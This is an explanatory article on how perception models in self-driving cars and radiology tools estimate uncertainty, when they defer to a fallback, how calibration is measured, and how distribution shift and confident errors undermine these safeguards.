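# Uncertainty estimates and the cost of labels in self-driving and medical-imaging AI

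## How perception models are used in cars and hospitals, and what changes after release

A perception model is a computer program, today nearly always a neural network, that turns raw sensor data into a description of what is there, such as a pedestrian twenty metres ahead or a suspicious spot in the left lung. Developers train the model on examples for which someone has already established the correct answer, called the label. Self-driving cars use perception models to locate other road users, and hospitals use them to find, outline or measure structures in medical scans. A wrong output can injure people in both settings, so designers provide a fallback for when the system does not act on the prediction. The car may slow or stop, a driver may take over, or a radiologist may read the scan.

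An uncertainty estimate from the model often triggers the fallback. This is any output that indicates how likely a prediction is to be wrong, or how far off it may be. The most familiar is confidence, the probability a model assigns to its own prediction. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *The Road to Safety* (2024), a review of uncertainty estimates in automated driving, gives an example: when a model classifies objects as cars with 80% confidence, it should be right 80% of the time. Models are often poorly calibrated, and the review warns that neural networks can be confidently wrong about inputs unlike their training data.

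### One camera frame through a driving system

In March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the software had done with each detection of her. Its investigation produced an unusually full public description of a driving system. The system is long out of date, but its separate stages make it easy to follow an error from one to the next.

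The car carried eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, a roof-mounted unit that measures distance with laser light. When a camera frame shows a person at the edge of the road, the software first detects that something is there. Tracking links this detection to earlier ones to estimate the object's heading and speed. Classification uses data from all three sensor types to label the object a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". Path prediction then generates several possible trajectories from the object's recent track and a goal based on its class. For an object classified as a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, the goal is usually to continue along that lane. The planner compares these trajectories with the car's own intended path and slows or steers the car where they cross.

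Each stage of the software works from the previous stage's output. In Uber's design, a change of class erased an object's tracking history, and the software treated any object classed as "other" as stationary because it had no goal assigned. The woman in Tempe was pushing a bicycle across the road. The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds, her class switched repeatedly between vehicle, "other" and bicycle, and each switch erased the history that would have shown her crossing. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of her predicted paths met the car's. The software then planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its class changes.

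Current systems have merged many of these stages. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driverless taxi in which one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time, and another predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates the car's trajectory. The first component passes on named objects and embeddings, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning is learned in training rather than defined by an engineer. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* contrasts embeddings with a hand-coded record for a vehicle, which might hold its type, its speed and whether a turn signal is on. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that a separate layer then checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and can block it.

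Tesla calls its software an "end-to-end driving network", according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). In its pure form, an end-to-end network turns raw pixels directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, vice president of onboard software at Tesla's competitor Waymo, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single network of this kind introduces risks. Whichever design is safer, engineers can compare each object a system outputs with a label, but if the system outputs only steering and speed, a perception error shows up mainly as bad driving.

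### Who can catch the error in a car

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, ranks automation by who drives and who monitors the road. In NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a Level 2 system assists continuously with steering, acceleration and braking, but the human still drives and monitors. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, so its driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the system drives and the human must be available to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no human driver within a limited service area, and a Level 5 system would need none on any road or in any conditions. NHTSA notes that consumers cannot yet buy a Level 4 or Level 5 car.

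Waymo's driverless taxis served 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Tesla's Robotaxi service covers parts of six metropolitan areas, but California's rules require a safety driver in every car in the San Francisco Bay Area. Tesla customers' own cars may get unsupervised driving in the second quarter of 2027, but only inside the Robotaxi zones, according to UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US*. In September 2026, Tesla also put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. These cars lack a permanently attached steering wheel and brake pedal, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

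A driver who is watching the road in a supervised car can overrule a wrong prediction even if the software gives no warning. In a Cybercab, nobody on board can take over, so either the software's own uncertainty estimate or a separate check on the planned path has to make the car slow down or stop.

### One scan through a radiology tool

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, processes scans with AI. The group has 17 algorithms of its own in clinical use and runs them more than 10,000 times in an average week. After an examination, routing software compares descriptive tags in the image files, such as the series name, with preset rules. If a rule fits, the images go to the matching algorithm on a computing cluster. The output goes back to the hospital's image archive or to other clinical systems. For four of the algorithms,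 a radiologist then accepts the result, rejects it or sends it to a specialist for rework. An accepted measurement can enter the written report, with a note that AI generated it.

Most of the Mayo tools process images, or outline and measure organs. A tool that searches for disease also gives each scan a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that serves as its confidence that the disease is present. It flags scans that score above a threshold.

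The harm that can result when software fails to flag a scan depends on the radiologist's role. When AI is the second reader, a radiologist reads every scan and the software gives another opinion, so a miss by the software does harm only if the radiologist also misses the finding or defers to the software's negative result. In triage, the software moves flagged scans to the front of the queue, so a radiologist still reads the scan if the software misses a stroke, but later. When the software is the sole reader, it clears scans below the threshold and no human looks at them, so there is no fallback for a confident miss. All 17 Mayo algorithms are used with a human in the process.

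### Counting right and wrong answers

Counting a tool's errors requires knowing the correct answer for each case. The reference standard is the procedure a field accepts as giving that answer, such as a biopsy or a panel of radiologists, and the label is its result for one case. In an example with invented numbers, a hospital runs a cancer-screening tool on 10,000 scans and obtains a label for each.

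| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly positive, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the model flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it leaves unflagged, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. Even with this sensitivity and specificity, only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are correct, because people without cancer outnumber those with it by 99 to one. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because the tool is correct on 95% of the scans, while a tool that never flagged anything would be correct on 99%.

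A lower threshold would catch some of the ten missed cancers but cause more false alarms. Driving involves the same trade-off. Uber's software delayed emergency braking for one second after it detected a hazard, and the company told the NTSB that it chose this design because it was concerned about false alarms and the extreme manoeuvres they would cause. Hospitals can find false alarms more easily than missed cancers, because flagged patients normally get further tests, which also produce labels. The ten missed cancers are among 9,415 unflagged scans, and finding them means paying for labels that nobody had a clinical reason to obtain.

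### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build a model and the data the model receives in use. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three forms by what changes and what stays fixed. Here, *x* is the input, a frame or a scan, and *y* is its correct answer.

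Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes, while *p(y | x)*, the correct answer for any given input, stays the same. In imaging, the usual causes include new scanners and altered scanning protocols, both listed by Cook and colleagues. Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues (2025) add the move to a different hospital in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare*. On the road, fog or snow causes covariate shift. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same in fog, but a network trained mostly on images from clear days has had few such examples.

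Prevalence shift, which statisticians usually call label shift, changes how common each answer is, *p(y)*, but not how cases of each kind look, *p(x | y)*. Dolin and colleagues give the example of flu, which means that more of the chest X-rays a tool processes in winter show pneumonia, though the pneumonia looks the same. On the road, a nearby concert can change how common pedestrians are without changing what they look like. After the crash in Tempe, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in 24 hours near the site, on a road with about 16,800 northbound vehicles on an average day. The NTSB added that a musical event had taken place nearby during the count, so the usual number was probably smaller, perhaps much smaller.

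When only prevalence changes, a tool's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but the share of its flags that are correct changes. If prevalence in the table rises from 1% to 10%, the same tool produces 900 correct flags and 450 false ones, so 67% of its flags are correct instead of 15%. It also misses 100 cancers instead of ten. The tool's confidence scores become inaccurate too. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is positive equal the prevalence odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on the image. A score that correctly meant 80% in a clinic with 10% prevalence should therefore mean about 27% in a screening programme with 1% prevalence.

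In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and correct answers, *p(y | x)*, changes while the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, stays the same. New medical guidelines are a typical cause. If a guideline raises the size at which a lung nodule calls for follow-up, a scan with a nodule just above the old limit changes from positive to negative, even though the image is identical. In driving, the correct labels for road users hardly change, but traffic rules do. If a state changed which lanes must stop for a school bus with flashing lights, the same camera frame would require a different response.

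Real cases don't always fit these definitions neatly. Dolin and colleagues also list changes in outcome prevalence among the causes of concept drift, probably because a change in prevalence changes the probability that a given image is positive, as in the Bayes calculation. The distinction is still useful because a hospital can look for the effects of a new scanner in unlabeled images, but needs fresh labels to detect pure concept drift, which leaves no trace in the image data.

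### Why a test before release does not settle accuracy in use

A model's performance depends on both the model and the cases it is used on. Dolin and colleagues write it as *M<sub>t</sub> = g(f, p<sub>t</sub>)*, where *f* is the model, *p<sub>t</sub>* the distribution of cases at time *t*, and *g* the chosen measure, such as accuracy. Performance changes with *p<sub>t</sub>* even if the developer freezes *f*. A test before release estimates *M* at time *t<sub>0</sub>*. Checking directly whether performance has since dropped by more than a tolerable margin *τ* (*M<sub>t0</sub> − M<sub>t1</sub> > τ*) requires labels from *t<sub>1</sub>*. In clinical use, such labels are often late, expensive or missing. An unchanged average can also hide a decline in one group of patients. A review cited by Dolin and colleagues found a post-deployment surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools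 registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

The steps around a model can fail while its accuracy stays the same. Cook and colleagues report that weekly runs of an algorithm for brain tractography, the mapping of nerve-fibre bundles, fell to zero at Mayo because the description of an MRI series had changed and no longer matched the routing rule. An accuracy test could not have exposed this fault, because the algorithm was producing no results to check.

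Developers also replace the model. Tesla released version 14 of its driving software in October 2025 and version 15 in November 2026, and results for one version may not hold for the next. The company claims version 15 improved "the critical intervention rate by 25x". It has not defined a critical intervention or named the baseline, as *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* points out, so an outsider cannot turn the claim into an error rate.

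Operators then take a tested system into new surroundings. Waymo began offering highway rides in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. By the following summer it had to recall the software in up to 3,871 units, according to NHTSA (2026), because cars could enter freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone, so it is unclear how much of the fault lay in perception. In November 2026 three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction zone in California. After this and a second incident, the state barred the company's robotaxis from its freeways and Waymo suspended commercial freeway trips in every market, as the Bulgarian newspaper Сега reported in *Waymo спря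 безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). Waymo had by then driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, but presumably few of those miles were through freeway roadworks.

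## Why confident errors do the most harm

A confident error is a wrong prediction to which the model gives high confidence, so it triggers no safeguard. Suppose a hospital uses software to clear head scans that show no bleeding in the brain, and a radiologist reads any scan for which the software puts the probability of a bleed above 0.5%. Two patients each have a small bleed, and the software gives probabilities of 0.1% for the first and 3% for the second. It wrongly rates "no bleed" as the likelier answer for both. The first patient goes home because of a confident error, while the second patient's scan goes to the radiologist because the error was an uncertain one. Deferral means sending a case to a fallback, here the radiologist, because the uncertainty estimate is too high. With a threshold of 0.05%, the hospital would have deferred both scans, so whether an error counts as confident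 depends on the threshold as well as the model.

A confident error isn't necessarily rare or severe. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a model whose training images show black dogs, white cats and brown cats. Colour is enough to tell the two animals apart in these images, so the model may learn to rely on it and confidently label a white dog a cat. It will then make the same error with every white dog, so the error will be common wherever white dogs are common. Severity is the harm an error does if nobody corrects it. A car that confidently mistakes a parked van for a parked lorry will usually drive the same way as if it had identified the van correctly.

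Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that confident errors caused by gaps in the training data tend to cluster in particular kinds of case, as with the white dogs, and that confidence scores are little help in finding them. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) reports the same problem in a model that recognises activities in first-person video. When the researchers tested it on activities they had left out of its training, every answer was bound to be wrong, yet its average confidence was 74%, compared with 66% on familiar activities. The unseen activities probably looked like familiar ones. When the researchers left out the rarest activities instead, the uncertainty estimate picked them out better than chance.

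### The argument for uncertainty estimates

The case for uncertainty estimates as a safety measure rests on three premises:

1. A perception model will make errors in use, however carefully its developers train it.
2. A fallback exists that costs less than an error.
3. The fallback starts only if the uncertainty estimate crosses a threshold.

If all three conditions hold, the harm depends on how well the uncertainty estimate separates wrong predictions from right ones. A wrong prediction with high uncertainty leads to an extra reading of the scan or a slower journey, while an equally severe error made with high confidence causes its full harm.

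*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons to expect errors even with larger training sets. There are far too many possible images for any dataset to cover, and some noise in the data is irreducible. If two scans look alike but only one patient has a bleed, no model can get both right from the image alone.

An untreated bleed is plainly worse than taking up a radiologist's time, but the downside of a driving fallback is harder to judge. The third premise holds for a tool that reads scans alone or a driverless car with no independent check on its perception, but not where a radiologist or an attentive driver is checking anyway.

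*Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (Aravantinos and Schlicht) argues in safety-engineering terms that an uncertainty estimate does not make the network fail less often, but may detect a fault while the system is running so that another part of the system can react. The estimate's value for safety therefore depends on the share of faults it detects, which ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, calls diagnostic coverage. Confident errors lower that share because they remain undetected. Engineers would need to measure coverage separately for each kind of fault, such as a missed pedestrian or a car mistaken for a pedestrian.

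### When to defer

Let *q* be the probability that a prediction is wrong, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong prediction and *C* the cost of the fallback. Acting costs *qL* on average and deferring costs *C*, so the system should act only when

*q < C / L*

This is a form of Chow's rule, which *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces to a 1970 paper. According to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), such thresholds are attractive because they turn a raw uncertainty estimate into a decision rule that others can audit.

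In the head-scan example, suppose a missed bleed is 200 times as bad as an extra reading. The threshold is then 1/200, or 0.5%. Sicking and colleagues give a sample requirement that software for outlining structures in CT scans produce no outline unless its certainty is at least 99.5%. By Chow's rule, that requirement implies that a wrong outline is also 200 times as bad as no outline.

| True probability of a bleed | Average cost of clearing the scan | Cost of an extra reading |
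|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 10 | 1 |

If the model assigns a 0.1% probability of a bleed to each scan in a group where 5% actually show one, the software clears them all and misses 50 bleeds per 1,000 scans. The average loss is 10 units per scan, compared with 1 unit for having each scan read. If the model made the opposite mistake and assigned 5% when the true rate was 0.1%, the hospital would have every scan read, at a loss of 1 unit each instead of an average of 0.2 for clearing them. Understating the risk therefore adds 9 units of loss per scan, while overstating it by the same amount adds 0.8.

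An inaccurate estimate does no harm as long as it falls on the correct side of the threshold. A model that gave 1% for these scans would be badly calibrated, but the hospital would still defer them. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with a fallback whose penalty is a fifth of the penalty for an error. The system should then act on any answer that is more than 80% likely to be right, whether that probability is 88% or 96%.

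Chow's rule gives the lowest average cost only if the probabilities are true. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that it is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Developers can also choose the threshold by its results on cases for which they have labels. Gaus and colleagues give a formula for the average cost per case, which in the notation above is

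*J = L × risk × coverage + C × (1 − coverage)*

Coverage is the share of cases where the system acts, and risk is the share of those where it is wrong. The developer computes *J* at many thresholds and picks the threshold with the lowest *J*. In the first-person video test, the model was wrong on 36.5% of all clips and on 19.9% of the tenth it was most confident about. Acting on even that tenth is better than using the fallback only if an error does less than about five times as much harm as the fallback.

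Using the same penalty for every error is often too crude. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (2026) describes driver-monitoring software that chooses its threshold using separate penalties for missing an unsafe state, for other errors and for abstaining. The software also accounts for how long each response takes.

### Braking and handover

The harm a driving fallback can do changes from moment to moment. Hard braking on an empty street causes a short delay and some discomfort, but with a lorry close behind it can cause a crash. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a penalty for falling back that varies from case to case, and a car would need this version. Hendrickx and colleagues note that most of the literature assumes a constant penalty.

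A car should take milder precautions at lower probabilities of danger. With invented harm scores of 10,000 for hitting a pedestrian, 200 for hard braking in traffic and 1 for easing off the accelerator, the car should brake hard when the probability that its path is blocked exceeds 2%, but ease off above 0.01%. To apply these thresholds, the planner needs probabilities from the perception software. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, by McAllister, Gal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical car whose perception software detects an oncoming vehicle but misses its flashing indicator. Given only the software's most likely answer, the planner would have no indication that the vehicle might turn, but with probabilities it could allow for that.

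The fallback also takes time, so an uncertainty estimate helps on the road only if it rises early enough for the car to slow down. A car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres per second, or almost 140 metres during a five-second handover. When Uber's software had 0.3 seconds left to steer around the pedestrian in Tempe, there was no time for a handover, so even an accurate warning at that point would have been almost useless.

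A badly chosen fallback can cause an accident. Gaus and colleagues simulated a robot that had to pass through a narrow passage and could stop and wait whenever the model's uncertainty was high. When the fallback was to drive straight on instead of waiting, collisions rose substantially. The simulation was very simple, with activity labels assigned arbitrarily to left, right and straight, but it shows that the fallback can fail, a possibility the cost formula leaves out, as its authors acknowledge.

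### Whether the second reader corrects the error

The head-scan example assumes that the extra reading always corrects the error. If the radiologist catches only a share *r* of the bleeds on deferred scans, the expected loss from deferring is *C + q(1 − r)L*, because some bleeds still go untreated. Deferring is then worthwhile only when *q > C / (rL)*. If the radiologist catches half, the threshold doubles from 0.5% to 1%.

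Researchers often estimate the benefit of deferral by assuming that people decide a deferred case as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read descriptions of patients in acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They worked on three cases alone and then on six with a model's predictions. For about half of the clinicians, the software replaced the model's wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you". The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so the test does not depend on the quality of any uncertainty estimate.

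For conditions that the model got wrong, clinicians made the correct treatment decision 62% of the time when working alone, 50% when they saw the wrong prediction, and 55% when the model deferred. The difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant, but after a deferral clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, a statistically significant rise from 31% when working alone. Unnecessary treatments returned to about the level seen without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the deferral to mean that the condition was absent, even though each had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

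The study was an online survey with no real patients at risk. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, which suggests that training could help. However, the clinicians who had used the tools were also older, and more of them were physicians.

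If radiologists missed 42% of the bleeds on deferred scans, deferring a scan with a 5% chance of a bleed would result in an average loss of 5.2 units. That is about half the average loss from clearing the scan, but five times the figure used in the simple rule.

### False alarms

Even a perfectly calibrated model will produce many false alarms under Chow's rule. Of 200 scans that each have a 0.5% chance of a bleed, 199 on average show none. Deferring them all is still justified if one missed bleed costs as much as 200 readings. But a radiologist who finds nothing in scan after scan may read deferred scans faster, and a driver may start to ignore a car that keeps asking for help on clear roads. The share of errors that the fallback corrects, *r*, then falls as deferrals rise. A hospital that lowers its threshold to catch more bleeds could end up missing more, so it should measure *r* at the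 deferral rate it plans to use.

### Accuracy, redundant sensors and operating limits

Some argue that better accuracy, redundant sensors or fixed operating limits protect people more than a model's uncertainty estimates do. Some of the evidence from Gaus and colleagues supports this view. They trained the same network on different shares of the training data, from 5% to 70%, and checked whether its uncertainty estimates ranked wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones. The ranking became reliable only once accuracy reached about 33% on one dataset, 58% on another and 70% on a third. A weak model therefore needs better accuracy before its uncertainty estimates are much use.

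The choice between a more accurate model and an uncertainty estimate depends on costs. Suppose software clears 10,000 scans and misses 20 bleeds, and those misses cost 4,000 units. A better model that halves the misses saves 2,000 units. An uncertainty estimate that catches half of them by deferring 500 scans saves 1,500, because reading the deferred scans costs 500. The better model saves more if both improvements cost the same to develop, but it still misses ten bleeds, some of which an uncertainty estimate could catch. McAllister and colleagues leave open whether developers should work on the model or the estimate first. They argue that reducing the errors of individual components is necessary but not sufficient, because acceptable errors in several components can add up to a disaster.

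Redundant sensors can catch confident errors that the model's own uncertainty estimate cannot. If a camera network confidently misses a pedestrian, a lidar may still detect an obstacle. But Aravantinos and Schlicht point out that redundancy reduces failures only if the parts fail independently, and two networks trained on the same images may both mistake white dogs for cats. The system also needs a way to decide between sensors that disagree, and Aravantinos and Schlicht suggest using uncertainty estimates for this.

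Fixed operating limits work best when the car can follow them without perceiving anything. A robotaxi can stay off freeways using only a map, but it can avoid construction zones only if it recognises them. Waymo acknowledged in its recall report that its cars may have failed to do so.

By definition, a model's own uncertainty estimate does not flag its confident errors. Catching them has to depend on something that fails for different reasons, such as another sensor, a map-based limit or a radiologist who reads every scan. An uncertainty estimate can still reduce the harm from errors the model is less confident about. To find out how many of the model's errors the estimate catches, a hospital or carmaker needs labels for both the cases it flagged and the cases it didn't.

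## What uncertainty estimates measure, how they are produced and when they break down

A perception model's prediction can be uncertain because the image is noisy or lacks the information needed for an answer, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. It can also be uncertain because the training data contained too few similar images, which they call epistemic uncertainty.

A pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van creates aleatoric uncertainty. *The Road to Safety* lists such occlusion among the causes of this uncertainty in driving, along with sensor noise, distance and bad weather. Training on more images would not reveal what is behind the van, so the car should slow down until it has a better view. A new hospital scanner mainly causes epistemic uncertainty. A radiologist may see a tumour clearly in its images, but a network trained on another manufacturer's scans may misread them.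 Training on labelled images from the new scanner would help. Fog can raise both kinds of uncertainty, since it hides road users and may be rare in the training data.

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. For a yes-or-no question it is 0 bits if the answer is certain and 1 bit if both answers are equally likely. *The Road to Safety* gives the usual way to split it, which needs predictions from several networks trained on the same data:

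*total uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction*

*aleatoric uncertainty = average entropy of the individual predictions*

*epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric*

In this invented example, four networks each give the probability that a person is present or that a scan shows a bleed.

| Case | Probabilities from the four networks | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
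| Person hidden behind a van | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar scanner, networks disagree | 99%, 99%, 1%, 1% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Unfamiliar scanner, networks agree | 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The average prediction is 50% both for the hidden person and for the scan on which the networks disagree, so a single confidence score would be the same for both. If all four networks give a 1% probability of a bleed and the patient does have one, their epistemic uncertainty is zero because they agree, even though a lack of training data caused the error. *The Road to Safety* also describes a stricter definition, in which aleatoric uncertainty is the error that even the best possible model would make, but this cannot be computed because nobody has that model.

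In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) argue that aleatoric uncertainty is more useful than epistemic uncertainty once a model is in use, because epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data and models improve. This is plausible for cars and pedestrians on ordinary streets, which the training data cover well, but less so for a tool that a hospital has just connected to a new scanner.

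### Calibration and its error measure

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Developers sort labelled predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were right. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions:

*ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub> / n) × |confidence<sub>b</sub> − accuracy<sub>b</sub>|*

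The next table applies the formula to 1,000 invented predictions.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share right | Gap (points) | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 55% | 53% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 60–70% | 100 | 65% | 60% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 70–80% | 100 | 75% | 68% | 7 | 0.7 |
| 80–90% | 200 | 85% | 77% | 8 | 1.6 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 97% | 91% | 6 | 3.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 85% | 79% | | 6.0 |

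The ECE is 6 percentage points, or 0.06. The 500 predictions in the top bin have an average confidence of 97%, so 15 of them should be wrong, but 45 are. In the lowest bin, a 6-point gap would only raise the error rate from 45% to 51%. A 6-point gap counts the same in either bin, although in the top bin it triples the number of confident errors.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the result also depends on how developers choose the bins and is unstable on small test sets. In a bin with ten predictions, one more error lowers the share of correct predictions by 10 percentage points. The paper therefore also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, which needs no bins and also rewards accuracy.

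For object detection, *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of ECE that counts a detection as correct if its centre is close enough to that of a real object. Objects the detector misses have no confidence score, so they don't enter the formula. A detector could therefore be perfectly calibrated by this measure and still miss pedestrians.

### Calibrated on average, wrong in a subgroup

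Suppose a tool assigns 90% confidence to each of 1,000 scans, 900 from a hospital's old scanner and 100 from a new one. It is right on 855 of the old scanner's images (95%) and 45 of the new scanner's (45%). Overall it is right on 900 of 1,000, so its calibration error is zero, even though its confidence on the new scanner's images is twice its accuracy. The hospital would notice only if it calculated accuracy separately for each scanner, and 100 labels from the new scanner would be enough to show a gap this large.

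Beemelmanns and colleagues found that calibration differed greatly between types of object. They tested a camera-based and a lidar-based detector on nuScenes, a public set of urban driving recordings with ten object classes, many of them much rarer than cars. They averaged the calibration error over the classes so that rare ones counted equally. One of their corrections was isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence score with the accuracy observed at about that score in labelled data. A single correction for all classes reduced the camera model's error only from 8.6 to 7.5 points, while a separate correction for each class reduced it to 3.0. The lidar model's error fell from 15.5 to 9.9 points with a single correction and to 1.9 with separate ones.

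Correcting each group separately requires enough labels in every group. A carmaker can collect thousands of labelled examples of traffic cones, but a hospital may see only a few cases of a rare tumour in a year.

### Ranking errors and the risk-coverage curve

Selective prediction means deferring uncertain cases and acting on the rest. *UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, describes testing this with a risk-coverage curve. Developers sort labelled cases by uncertainty, remove the most uncertain ones step by step and plot the error rate among the remaining cases (risk) against the share of cases left (coverage).

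If a tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong, its risk is 10% at full coverage. Suppose the 200 most uncertain scans include 70 of the errors. Deferring them leaves 30 errors in 800 scans, a risk of 3.75%. Deferring the next 300, which include 20 errors, leaves 10 errors in 500 scans, a risk of 2%. If the uncertainty estimate were unrelated to the errors, risk would stay at about 10% however many scans the hospital deferred. The area under the risk-coverage curve summarises the ranking in one number, and lower is better.

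A model can be well calibrated and still rank its errors badly. In a screening programme where 1% of patients have cancer, a tool that gives every scan a 1% probability is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot help a radiologist decide which scans to read. A tool that always gave a tenth of the true probability would be poorly calibrated but would still put the scans in the right order. Good ranking is enough if the hospital picks its deferral threshold from results on labelled cases, but Chow's rule also needs calibrated probabilities.

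### Softmax scores and temperature scaling

The last layer of a classification network produces one raw number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

*p<sub>k</sub> = exp(z<sub>k</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>)*

These probabilities always add up to 100%, even if the image shows none of the classes. A network whose only classes are cars, cyclists and pedestrians must therefore divide the 100% among those three when the camera films a horse.

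Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number *T* before the softmax. With logits of 4 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 98% at *T* = 1 and 88% at *T* = 2. Developers choose the *T* that makes the correct answers for a set of held-out cases most probable. The method never changes which class comes first, and it adds almost no computation on a vehicle. It relies on new cases resembling the held-out ones and doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities for them. A single *T* also can't correct a model that is overconfident about cones and underconfident about cars.

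*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) states that temperature scaling leaves the ranking of cases by uncertainty unchanged, but this is guaranteed only with two classes. With three or more, raising the temperature can swap the order of a case with one close rival to the top class and a case with two moderately close rivals, so the risk-coverage curve can change too.

For a continuous output such as distance, a network can learn to give a standard deviation *σ* along with its prediction. *The Road to Safety* gives the loss for one training example, the quantity that training tries to make small:

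*loss = (error)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²*

If the predicted distance is off by 2 metres, the loss is 7.3 for a learned spread (*σ*) of 0.5 metres, 1.2 for 2 metres and 2.3 for 10 metres. Training therefore penalises both overconfidence and needless caution. Ries and colleagues cite earlier work in which *σ* rose with occlusion, distance and poor image quality. The network produces *σ* in only one pass, but the raw values are usually miscalibrated.

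### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, each trained from different random starting weights. The ensemble averages the networks' predictions and uses their disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty. *The Road to Safety* defines disagreement as the sum of the distances between each network's probabilities and the average, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Dividing this sum by the number of networks gives the epistemic uncertainty in the table of bits above.

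The method relies on the networks disagreeing where the training data provided little guidance. They may not, because they usually learn from the same images and may all make the white-dog error. *The Road to Safety* reports that training each network on a different part of the data instead made performance worse in the work that introduced deep ensembles.

Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero. Developers normally switch it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same image through the network several times. The spread of the answers approximates what a Bayesian calculation over all plausible network weights would give, but it is not guaranteed to be calibrated. Lechuga López and colleagues list medical uses of both methods, including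 dropout to classify tissue images and ensembles to estimate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat from ultrasound images.

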